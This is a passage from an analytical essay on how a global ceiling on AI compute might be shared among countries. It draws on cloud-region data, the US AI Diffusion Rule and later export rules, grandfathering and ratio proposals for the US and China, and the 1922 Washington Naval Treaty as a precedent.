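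Malaysia was in the Compute South, with one region and only V100s. Taiwan was also in the Compute South, even though TSMC makes almost all of the advanced chips that the Compute North was renting out. Taiwan would have the world's largest count under the fabrication rule but one of the smaller ones under the location rule.

In 2025, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu returned to the question in *人工智能计算主权* (in English, "AI Compute Sovereignty"). They added three European companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, bringing the sample to nine companies with about 70% of the world market. Besides how much AI compute each country had on its territory, they now recorded the nationality of the companies that owned the data centres there and of those that supplied the chips. These three measures correspond to three of the five attribution rules.

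According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 cloud regions in the sample had AI chips. These regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The Decoder groups the same regions by the nationality of the company that runs them. The table's figure of 57 for all other countries is the remainder of the 132.

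| | Regions with AI chips on its territory | Regions with AI chips run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (hosts) or Europe (companies) | 27 | 6 |
| All other countries | 57 | 0 |

The United States hosts a fifth of the regions, but American companies own two-thirds of all regions, so at least 61 of those they run must be abroad. Europe also hosts a fifth, but European companies own less than a twentieth. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that only the United States, China and a few European countries have domestically owned AI data centres on their own territory. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic made from the Oxford data, shows domestic chip suppliers only in the United States and China, with American companies supplying over 95% of the chips.

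The zero in the table's last row is partly a result of the method. All nine companies come from the United States, China or Europe, so an Indian or Korean cloud company could not have appeared. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local companies may matter a good deal in their home markets.

A more serious limitation for setting shares is that a region counts as one whether it contains a few hundred chips or a hundred thousand. By number of regions, China was slightly ahead of the United States in 2023, but Epoch AI now estimates from customs data that the United States has about seven times as much compute. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked their interviewees for quantities, but nobody would give a number, because cloud companies treat these as highly confidential. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has adopted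 and automated their method. The OECD's *AI compute* now covers smaller units than regions and includes Google's TPUs, but it still records only whether a type of chip is available, not how many there are. The Oxford studies are poor evidence of how much compute hosts and owners each have, though they are good evidence that the two differ.

Richardson and colleagues used investment as a rough measure of the quantity of compute. They searched public sources for data-centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, existing or planned, with investments of $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the investment. Among projects that involved AI, the American share of investment was 56%. Projects operated by domestic companies made up only 11% of total investment, and the researchers could not identify an operator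 for another 36%. American companies therefore accounted for three-quarters of the investment in projects whose operator was known. The search ended in 2024, many projects published no figures, and the sample probably misses a lot of Chinese capacity.

These numbers can be applied to Epoch AI's estimate to show roughly what an ownership rule would do. If American companies run everything in the United States, and 48% of the 18% that lies outside both the United States and China, then grandfathering by ownership instead of location would raise the American share from 72% to about 81%. The share of countries other than the United States and China would fall from 18% to about 9%. The calculation treats operators as owners and investment as compute, so it could easily be off by several percentage points, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 71% for five American companies alone.

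### Whether the makers already own the right to compute

A deeper objection is that nobody has the right to divide the chips, because they already belong to someone. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave this view its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that goods have owners from the start, because people make them from materials they have bought and with labour they have paid for. In his view, a holding is just if its owner acquired it fairly or received it from someone who had, however unequal the result. Nvidia paid its engineers, TSMC paid for its machines and Amazon paid for its chips. A treaty that took a tenth of the chips for countries with none would therefore, on this view, take property from owners who had done nothing wrong.

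This argument gives companies a strong claim but does little for governments. The American government did not design or buy Amazon's chips, so it cannot use Nozick to claim 72% of a world ceiling. If anyone is entitled to a share, it is Amazon, wherever it is based. Government restrictions have also shaped present holdings. Since 2022, the United States has barred its companies from selling advanced chips to willing Chinese buyers. China's holdings would probably be larger without those rules, and Nozick's theory does not support a distribution that a government produced by blocking voluntary sales.

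Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, defended international redistribution in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that nobody deserves to be born above an oil field. Natural resources are already there to be taken, and a country that takes them leaves less for others and so owes them a justification. He thought people who did not know which country they would live in would agree to redistribute the benefits of resources. In his view, this reasoning applied less easily to personal talents, which are part of who a person is.

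That argument applies to only a small part of a data centre, namely the copper in the cables, the minerals in the chips and perhaps the river water that cools them. Most of a chip's value comes from design and from manufacturing by companies such as Taiwan's TSMC, not from natural resources. Luck did play some part. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that cloud companies concentrated their best chips in the United States because the first large group of AI developers happened to be there, and that this early lead then sustained itself. But the case for redistribution is weaker when people have built on a lucky start than when a country happens to have a mineral deposit.

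Beitz's second argument does not depend on where resources come from. He argued that countries that trade and invest together form a single system of cooperation, whose members owe each other fair terms. *Silicon Borders* applies this to AI. It argues that computing power is becoming as necessary to economic life as energy or trade routes, so a shared world economy has to distribute access to it fairly, even though people made it. It adds that one country's restrictions may be unfair to poorer trading partners, and that they coerce people who had no say in them.

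Those arguments don't single out compute, because they would apply to medicines, fertiliser and any other product that a modern economy depends on. They also don't show that chips must be divided, since a fair system of cooperation could compensate poor countries in money and leave the chips where they are. *Silicon Borders* concedes that AI infrastructure helps a country mainly when its institutions can put the technology to good use. Most of its criticism is aimed at American export controls, which one government imposes on others. The charge of coercion would be weaker against a ceiling that states had agreed to, though any state that had refused to sign could still make it.

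A ceiling supplies a better argument for redistribution than either of Beitz's, though nobody appears to have developed it for AI compute. The closest parallel is with limits on emissions. Without a ceiling, the American company's purchase of 10,000 chips does not stop a Kenyan company from ordering 10,000 more, if it has the money and the factories can supply them. Once the world has reached a ceiling, the American purchase does prevent the Kenyan one, because the agreement has made permission to run a chip scarce. When a government limits pollution, a manufacturer's ownership of a furnace gives it no prior claim to the emission permits the government creates. Similarly, the cloud company would own its chips but have no prior claim to the right to run them under a world limit. That right would be valuable only because every other state, including Kenya, was restraining itself, so Kenya could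 reasonably ask for something in return.

At Scher and colleagues' price for H100s, the cluster in Malaysia cost roughly $310 million. If the ceiling doubled the price of existing chips, the company would gain another $310 million without having designed, built or risked anything to earn it. The company has a claim to the original $310 million because it paid that much for the chips, but it has no similar claim to the gain, which would come from other people's restraint.

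Some of Nozick's reasoning supports this. He accepted that taking unowned things is unjust if it leaves others worse off than before, so nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. A researcher who invents a drug and refuses to sell it, however, leaves others no worse off than if he had never lived, because they can still get the same materials. A chipmaker resembles the researcher when there is no limit on compute, but under a binding limit, a company that holds a large part of the permitted total is more like the owner of the water hole.

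A defender of property rights can object that governments would create the scarcity themselves by forbidding everyone to do something harmless and then handing out exemptions, as medieval guilds did with the right to bake bread. The strength of this objection depends on the reason for the ceiling. Nozick allowed a community to prohibit activities that put other people at serious risk, provided it compensated those whom the prohibition disadvantaged. If large amounts of AI compute really are dangerous, the scarce resource is the amount of danger the world can tolerate, which no company made and which is similar to the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb carbon dioxide. If states adopt a ceiling only to preserve a balance of power, there is no such common resource, and the guild comparison is much harder to answer.

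The argument from scarcity also has different implications for old and new chips. If a government ordered a company to switch off a cluster bought before anyone had proposed a limit, the company could reasonably expect compensation, up to the remaining value the machines would have had without the limit. A company that ordered chips after the treaty came into force would have a weaker case, because it would have known the terms. The argument rules out the present owners' claim to the new right but does not establish who should hold it instead. It is compatible with equal shares per person or with an auction whose proceeds go to every member state.

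## Country caps in United States chip export rules

The AI Diffusion Rule, a United States export rule of January 2025, is the closest any government has come to writing national compute shares into law. It capped the number of advanced AI chips for each of more than 100 countries. The United States imposed these caps without the other countries' agreement and set none for itself. It dropped the caps before companies had to comply, so the rule shows how a government might write such shares and how others react, but not how the shares would work in practice.

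### How the caps worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, set out the rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies had previously needed a licence to send advanced AI chips only to certain countries. The new rule required one for every country, with exceptions. It covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, less than a third of an H100's rating, and some slower ones. It also applied to chips made abroad with American technology, including TSMC's.

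Eighteen places were exempt from the caps: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose them because their governments had measures to keep chips from reaching hostile states and because their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies based there could buy unlimited chips after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. BIS would continue to refuse nearly all export applications for Macau and about 20 states under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia.

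Every other country got the same cap of 790 million TPP, or nearly 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027 combined. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the cap. If a chip broke or its owner sold it abroad, the country could replace it. A government could get up to double the cap by giving the United States security assurances, but none had done so when the rule came out.

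Each cap applied to a country, but that country's government had no say in who used it. BIS would license individual buyers, each of whom had to show a purchase order, and would publish a running total. A few commercial data centres could have used up India's cap before an Indian ministry tried to buy chips for hospitals.

Small orders needed no licence. A buyer, counted together with its parent company and subsidiaries, could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. These orders did not count towards the cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips. Thirty such buyers could have imported about 50,000 H100s every year, as many as the cap allowed over three years. BIS accepted this because each order would contain far too few chips to train the most advanced models.

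Companies that wanted more could also apply for approval as "validated end users". BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips a company bought before approval counted against the host country's cap, while purchases after approval counted only against the company's own limit. For a company from a capped country, that limit rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064 million (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. It applied separately in each country where the company had approval, and several approved companies could operate in the same country. BIS set these limits to keep each company about a year behind the cluster size that BIS thought the most advanced models would need.

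BIS set no fixed limit on the number of chips that approved companies from the United States and the exempt countries could hold, but they could place at most 25% of their compute in capped countries, and at most 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States, where the rule set no maximum. An American cloud company with a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 at home. It could have placed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's entire cap, without using any of that cap. To use its full 25%, it would have had to spread its chips over at least four capped countries.

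| Recipient | Limit | Roughly, in H100s | Counts towards the host country's cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company based in an exempt country, buying for use there | None | No limit | There is no cap |
| All licensed buyers in a capped country together | 790 million TPP, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| The same, if the government gave assurances | Up to 1,580 million TPP | 100,000 | Yes |
| One buyer making small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | No |
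| Approved company from a capped country | 633 million TPP, rising to 5,064 million | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Approved company from an exempt country or the United States | 7% of its compute in one capped country, 25% in all | Depends on the company | No |

An approved company had to pass a yearly security audit by outside assessors, report its chips to BIS twice a year, and show that it did not depend on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment. A company from a capped country also had to give BIS a list of its customers. Under the guidelines, its approval depended on an arrangement between its government and the United States, and BIS could revoke the approval if either side ended that arrangement.

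### Why headquarters mattered as well as location

If BIS had restricted chips only by destination, a Chinese company could have opened an office in France and bought an unlimited number. BIS cited press reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. Since 2023, it had therefore required licences for companies whose ultimate parent was in China or another embargoed country, wherever they operated. This requirement outlasted the caps, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed it in May 2026 guidance.

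The Diffusion Rule extended this test to companies from capped countries. A buyer in France could use the exemption only if its parent company was also in an exempt country or the United States. BIS also limited the share of their compute that American and allied companies could place in capped countries, partly because a trusted company's chips can still be stolen or resold if the host country does little to prevent it.

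BIS also considered who used the chips. A buyer under the exemption had to promise not to rent companies from outside the exempt group enough computing power to train the largest closed models (those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, whose weights their developers keep private). The rule thus combined attribution by location, by the owner's nationality and by the user's nationality. In the earlier example, the American company's 10,000 H100s in Malaysia would have used about a fifth of Malaysia's cap if the company had no approval, and none of it if the company had approval. The French customer's nationality would not have changed Malaysia's count in either case.

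Combining several tests can produce conflicting answers. For a Brazilian company that wanted to build a data centre in France, one provision made approval likely because the chips would go to France, while another applied a country cap because the company was Brazilian. BIS planned to total licensed chips by destination, which suggests that it would have counted these chips under France, not Brazil. A treaty would need to say which test prevails, since the two governments would have opposite interests in the answer.

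### The defence and the objections

BIS argued that even allied countries posed some risk of theft or diversion, and that the risk was greatest for the largest clusters. It wanted those clusters in places where it trusted both the government and the operator. The caps would also encourage companies to seek approval and accept BIS's security conditions. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added that 50,000 advanced chips per country would be enough to serve governments, health-care providers and local businesses. The rule put no new limits on countries' use of American AI models over the internet. BIS did not expect American companies to supply the world from the United States alone, and thought they might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead.

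The capped countries, Nvidia and its competitor AMD all objected strongly, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The companies argued that the limits could drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they might not be able to count on the United States for AI. All three companies stood to lose business. Huawei's output is also only a small fraction of Nvidia's, so few countries could have switched to Chinese chips right away. The argument is stronger over the long term, because a government that expects another country to ration its supply has good reason to help a rival supplier grow.

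The European Commission objected more to the distinction between countries than to the size of the cap. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were exempt. Poland, Portugal and Austria had caps, while Germany and Spain did not, although all five belong to a single market. A spokesperson said that EU countries cooperated closely with the United States on security and should be able to buy chips without limits. Raising the cap to 60,000 chips would not have resolved this objection, because Poland would still have had a cap and Germany would not.

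### From caps to bargaining

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, quotes BIS as saying that the rule would have stifled innovation and reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". However, the rule remained in the regulations, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge the risk of ignoring it for themselves. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the announcement legally counted as a rule.

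The Trump administration planned to replace the caps with separate agreements for each country, as Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported. Countries with money and influence could do much better this way. The agreement with the United Arab Emirates that Egan describes covers 500,000 chips a year, ten times what the country's cap would have allowed in three years. The actual difference may be smaller, because approved companies could also have brought many chips into the Emirates under the old rule. But a country with less to offer would have no published entitlement to rely on.

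In January 2026 the administration set a different kind of limit for China, one tied to American supply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100, and for chips of similar or lower performance. A BIS press release (2026) lists conditions that include independent testing in the United States and customer screening by the Chinese buyer. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the volume made for the American market, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026).

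An advantage of a percentage over the Diffusion Rule's fixed number is that nobody has to predict how fast the industry will grow. A percentage also makes one country's supply depend on another country's purchases. If BIS compares sales of each model separately, China's limit will fall as American buyers move from the H200 to newer chips, even if Chinese demand rises. Some analysts have proposed fixing the ratio of total compute between the two countries, but the percentage rule does not do this because it covers only sales of certain chips, not existing stocks.

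Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS would still normally refuse shipments to China from third countries, and that President Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips the day before the rule was published. Chips made in Taiwan would therefore have to enter the United States for testing before going to China, and could incur the duty on entry. BIS justified the sales by saying they would strengthen the American technology industry. China's share therefore depended partly on what its purchases were worth to the United States, which set the limit.

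BIS soon tried again to create a worldwide system. It sent a rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a system based on the size of each project. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are much more powerful than H100s, would get quick approval. Operators of medium-sized projects would have to disclose their business activities and allow American inspections. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more of the chips in one country would need negotiations between governments, security assurances and a commitment to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

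The draft thus replaced a national maximum with requirements that rose with the size of the purchase. Agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly required them to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure in their own countries. Similar terms elsewhere would double the capital a buyer needed, and few poor countries could raise that much, however great their need for chips. Tom's Hardware concludes that such terms would double the cost of a project, but this overstates the burden, because the investor would own the American data centre and could earn money from it. BIS did not explain why it withdrew the draft. An American official told Reuters that the proposal had never got beyond an early draft, although BIS had submitted it for review as a final rule.

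### The interim rule of November 2026

BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in an interim rule released on 16 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS's statement that the old rule "has never been enforced". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the country tiers and the approval programme for data centres. The new rule contains no national quotas and instead addresses Chinese companies' ability to rent, in other countries, chips that they cannot import.

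A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies from China or another embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one if they share computing resources or workloads, and that renting through an intermediary counts too. The rule also applies to chips already installed, so a data centre in Malaysia that takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips will need permission from BIS. The French developer in the earlier example could rent all 10,000 H100s without triggering this provision, but a Chinese developer could not.

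This provision sets a limit based on the user's nationality, but it doesn't cap China's total. Fifty unconnected data centres could each rent 700 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence, for a total of 35,000. BIS will also consider applications above the threshold case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). To turn the threshold into a national share, BIS would have to add up every Chinese company's rentals worldwide.

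Location still matters in one part of the rule. About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, and BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considered the risk of diversion there unusually high. One of the companies under suspicion, Singapore-based Megaspeed, supplies Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States can still bring chips into the five countries without a licence if they report to BIS every month, so an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

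The rule may go further than American law allows. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was outside its authority, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS also described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council at their direction, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. A treaty that counted compute by user would need clear national laws, since cloud companies would keep the records.

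### One cap for countries of very different size

The Diffusion Rule gave India and Luxembourg the same cap. This came to roughly 34 H100s per million inhabitants in India, which has about 1.45 billion people, and more than 70,000 per million in Luxembourg, which has fewer than 700,000. A uniform cap gives a large country less than the same population would get if it were divided into several states. The 17 capped members of the European Union have about 130 million people, less than a tenth of India's population, but their combined caps were 17 times India's.

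With Smith's count of 120 countries, the caps added up to about 5.9 million H100s, roughly a third of Stanford's estimate for the whole world. Many small and poor countries would have used almost none of their allowance, and the rule had no provision for transferring the unused part to other countries. The caps could therefore have held back the few countries that wanted large numbers of chips while leaving most of the permitted total unused.

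A uniform cap is easier to defend if its purpose is to prevent dangerous training runs, because a cluster of 50,000 H100s can train the same model in Luxembourg as in India. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would need about 58 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold that BIS used for the model weights it wanted to control. But a national total is a poor way to limit cluster size. Luxembourg could put its entire allowance in one building, while India could reach its cap with 50,000 chips spread over hundreds of universities, hospitals and companies, without having one large cluster.

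The fixed cap would also have shrunk relative to world AI compute, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If a country had filled its cap at the start of 2025 and added nothing else, its share of the world total would have fallen by more than 90% in two years. BIS raised the limits for approved companies eightfold to allow for growth, but kept the country cap flat until the end of 2027.

In practice, larger countries would have obtained more chips mainly through the exceptions to the cap. Five approved companies in India could together have held about 1.6 million H100s by 2027, more than 30 times the national cap, and American companies could have added chips of their own. A small country with no company able to meet the security requirements would have had only the chips allowed under the cap, small orders and whatever foreign firms chose to build there. India would probably have ended up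 with far more compute than Luxembourg, but only if BIS approved the companies and kept approving them.

That arrangement was possible because one government wrote the rule and granted the exceptions. States negotiating a common ceiling could also start with equal caps and make exceptions for large countries, but whoever granted the exceptions would then decide most of the distribution. India would have little reason to accept 50,000 chips as a starting point if the rest depended on a rival's goodwill. India would be safer insisting on a formula that accounted for its size from the beginning.

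## Shares based on present holdings and the balance of power

Setting shares by the number of chips each country holds would favour the United States, while setting them by population would favour India. A global limit could hardly work without the United States, so negotiators would have to consider a formula based on chip holdings even if most states thought it unfair.

### Grandfathering

Grandfathering gives each state the same fraction of the ceiling as it already has of the world's compute:

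share = own holdings ÷ world holdings

allowance = share × ceiling

If the ceiling were set at the present world total, which Stanford puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and divided according to Epoch AI's customs-based percentages, the United States would be allowed about 12.3 million, China 1.7 million and all other countries together 3.1 million. If states agreed to halve the world's stock, the allowances would be about 6.2 million, 0.9 million and 1.5 million. Whatever the ceiling, every state would give up the same percentage of what it had.

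The case for the rule rests largely on that equal percentage. If the ceiling were set at the present level, every existing data centre could stay open and no company would have to sell chips to a foreign buyer who had been given the right to run them, so investors would keep the use of what they had paid for. The United States might agree to this formula because most others would require far more of it.

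Another argument for basing shares on present holdings is neutrality. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, made this argument about warships. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), he told the naval powers that each of them was as free to compete as the others and could find grounds for doing so. An agreement therefore had to take account of their existing strength. If negotiators instead ask what each state deserves, every state will have an answer that favours itself.

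If shares are based on present holdings, a state with no chips gets nothing, however high the ceiling, and can never catch up unless others give up part of their shares. If the ceiling is meant to make AI safer, this formula also gives the largest allowances to the states that did most to create the danger. It treats present holdings as the result of a fair contest, although American export controls have held China's down. Grandfathering would make the effect of those reversible controls an obligation that China could not undo. These objections are weaker if shares only start at present holdings and then change.

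### Hoarding and the choice of baseline

Grandfathering also gives states a reason to buy chips before holdings are measured. If governments announced that they would count chips in a year's time, and the world's stock kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3 times a year, it would rise from 17.1 million to about 56 million H100-equivalents by the count, even if nobody changed their plans. About 70% of the chips counted would have been added after the announcement.

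How much a state gains by hoarding depends on how large it already is. An extra chip adds one to the state's own holdings and one to the world's, so its share rises by

(1 − present share) ÷ world holdings.

If the ceiling were fixed in advance at 17.1 million chips, acquiring 100,000 more would add about 90,000 to China's allowance but only 28,000 to America's, because extra chips raise a share by less when it is already large. Small holders would gain most from each chip, although the United States could buy more of them. If every state increased its stock by half, the shares would stay the same and owners would have to switch off a third of their chips. Hoarding would do more harm if negotiators set the ceiling at the world's total holdings on the baseline date, because it would then raise the ceiling too.

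Setting the cutoff date in the past would keep nations from building more to raise their shares. Hughes proposed letting navies finish any cruiser, destroyer, submarine or aircraft carrier whose keel they had laid by 11 November 1921. He kept the plan secret until he announced it on 12 November, so no navy could lay another keel in time. Talks on AI compute would probably go on in public for months, so the cutoff would have to fall before they began.

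An earlier date also has drawbacks. Records get worse the further back inspectors look, and companies that bought chips in good faith after the date would get no credit for them. The choice of date also affects each country's share. China had 15% of known cluster performance in May 2025 and about 10% of world compute in the customs-based estimate of October 2026. Part of that difference comes from the change of method, but under a ceiling of 17.1 million H100-equivalents the full difference amounts to more than 850,000, so China would have good reason to argue for 2025.

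Negotiators could instead use a rolling baseline and recalculate the shares every few years from recent holdings. Once the ceiling binds, no state can hold more than its allowance, so shares change only when a state leaves part of its allowance unused and loses it at the next count. A latecomer that could not yet afford its full allowance would therefore lose part of it.

Negotiators could make last-minute purchases matter less by averaging each country's percentage share over several years before the treaty, which would give each year equal weight. If they averaged the stocks themselves, a late purchase would count almost as much as it would without averaging, because when stocks grow 3.3-fold a year, the final year makes up 72% of a three-year total.

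If shares are based on present holdings and inspectors count only the chips they have seen, countries have a reason to declare their chips, because each hidden chip lowers its owner's share. China could get credit for smuggled chips only by declaring them. This would help later inspections, although the United States might object to rewarding buyers of smuggled chips.

### Parity and fixed ratios

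Governments that care mainly about the balance of power could directly set the ratio between the leading states' shares. The simplest choice is equal shares. If other countries kept their 18%, the United States and China would get 41% each, or about 7 million H100-equivalents. The United States would have to give up more than 5 million, and China would have to quadruple its stock.

China could not reach parity alone, because Huawei produces so little compared with Nvidia. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, expects the gap to widen through 2027 even if Huawei makes twice as many chips as the highest public estimates suggest. China could therefore use a right to parity only by buying chips from American companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even their draft, which gives the two countries equal vetoes but does not require equal holdings, would cede the American technological lead.

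American writers have been more interested in keeping the US lead at a chosen size. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest an advantage over China of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below the 9 to 12 to 1 they think exists now. The United States would sell China only chips about as good as China's own widely available ones, and would limit the quantity to stay near that ratio. They consider the current cap on H200 sales to China, half the American volume, too generous.

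Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed a stricter limit in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). It would hold China's total compute, from domestic and imported chips together, to 10% of America's. Chip sales to China would stop when the American lead fell below 10 to 1 and could resume when it recovered.

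If the United States holds 12.3 million H100-equivalents, China's limit would be about 1.5 million at a US-to-China ratio of 8 to 1, 1.4 million at 9 to 1 and 1.2 million at 10 to 1. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate implies that China already has 1.7 million, so sales to China would stop immediately under any of the three ratios. If the true ratio is 12 to 1, China has about 1 million and could buy another half a million under the 8 to 1 target. Errors in estimating China's stock may matter more than the choice among these ratios.

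Both proposals would leave the American total unrestricted, so neither would set a global limit. Moolenaar also calls in his letter for an "ever-widening gap", and a constant ratio would widen the gap in absolute terms as long as both countries' stocks grow. His 10% is a maximum for China, and the United States would have no duty to sell China enough chips to reach it.

Both are targets for American export policy, which China has no part in setting. Before agreeing to such a ratio in a treaty, China would presumably want a limit on American compute too, and a guarantee that it could fill its own share. Without that guarantee, the United States could sign at 10 to 1 and then raise the ratio to 20 to 1 by refusing export licences. China would have reason to worry, because American policy has changed direction more than once. Phillips-Robins and Tan write that Washington generally sought a lead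 of one or two generations until 2022, then the largest lead possible, and recently moved back towards a limited one.

A guaranteed tenth might still appeal to China. If Huawei's output keeps falling relative to Nvidia's, China's share of the combined stock will tend to fall too, unless it can import or smuggle enough chips to compensate. But McGuire also believes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If he is right, a compute ratio would lock in China's disadvantage in the one area where it is behind, without counting its strengths, and Chinese negotiators would want concessions in return.

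It is uncertain what China would accept in return. It has refused to let its companies import certain American chips, such as Nvidia's H20. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better ones. If so, a promise of good chips could matter a lot to Beijing. Moolenaar's letter mentions reports of Chinese security concerns about Nvidia's products. If those concerns are sincere, China would care more about getting machines to make its own chips. Washington would find these much harder to concede, since Moolenaar supports limited chip sales partly because they keep China dependent on American hardware.

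### The Washington Naval Treaty

Japan accepted an inferior ratio in 1922 but received concessions in return. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning new capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that formed the core of a fleet. Hughes proposed that they abandon these programmes, scrap many older ships and build no new capital ships for ten years. The United States would scrap 15 unfinished ships, after spending more than $330 million on its building programme.

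The others agreed in large part because of money. In The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, John Maurer of the US Naval War College recounts that Japan's naval budget rose more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921, to almost a third of all national spending. Its economy shrank by more than 8% in 1921, and Britain's by 9.7%. The United States could best afford to keep building, and President Harding said privately that it would race if the others refused. But Congress wanted cuts, so he also had reason to settle.

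The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these totals, in tons of 2,240 pounds:

| | Capital ships kept at first | Long-term limit, capital ships | Limit, aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 526,000 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 559,000 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 297,000 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
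| France | 218,000 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 180,000 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The first column accounts for the few ships that the treaty let the United States and Britain complete and the older ones they then had to scrap. The long-term limits give the ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with about 1.67 each for France and Italy. These limits applied to replacements, so the fleets would approach the ratio only as ships wore out. Japan started at about 56% of American tonnage and could rise to 60%. Hughes had left France and Italy out of his original figures because the war had distorted the size of their navies. China could similarly claim that export controls have distorted its chip holdings.

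The hardest dispute over the baseline concerned the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes listed it among the unfinished ships to scrap, but according to WW2DB it had joined the fleet on 24 October 1921, less than three weeks before he spoke. Japan seems to have finished the ship late rather than rushed it, since a parliamentary answer in February that year had given mid-1921 as the probable completion date (Hansard, 1921). Japan kept *Mutsu* and gave up an older battleship. To restore the balance, as Naval Gazing (2018) explains, the United States completed two battleships that were more than 90% finished, and Britain, which had none under construction, could build two new ones. The dispute over one ship thus led to four more modern battleships in the other two navies. A treaty on compute would likewise have to settle whether to count chips that a company had received but not yet installed.

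Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of American strength, but the Americans insisted on 60%. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted 60% in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Without strong bases there, the American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan early in a war. Hughes gave up little by agreeing, because he expected Congress to refuse money for the bases anyway. Even with 60% of American battleship strength, Japan was dominant in the western Pacific.

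Hughes had also proposed totals for smaller warships in the same ratio, with 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines for the United States. The final treaty included neither total. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each and their guns to eight inches, but each navy could build as many as it liked. When the powers met again at Geneva in 1927, The Spectator's *Naval Limitation* observed that they had kept to the agreement on capital ships. But they had competed in cruisers, and Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference* notes that Britain and the United States could not agree on cruiser limits at Geneva. They agreed only in London in 1930, eight years after the first treaty.

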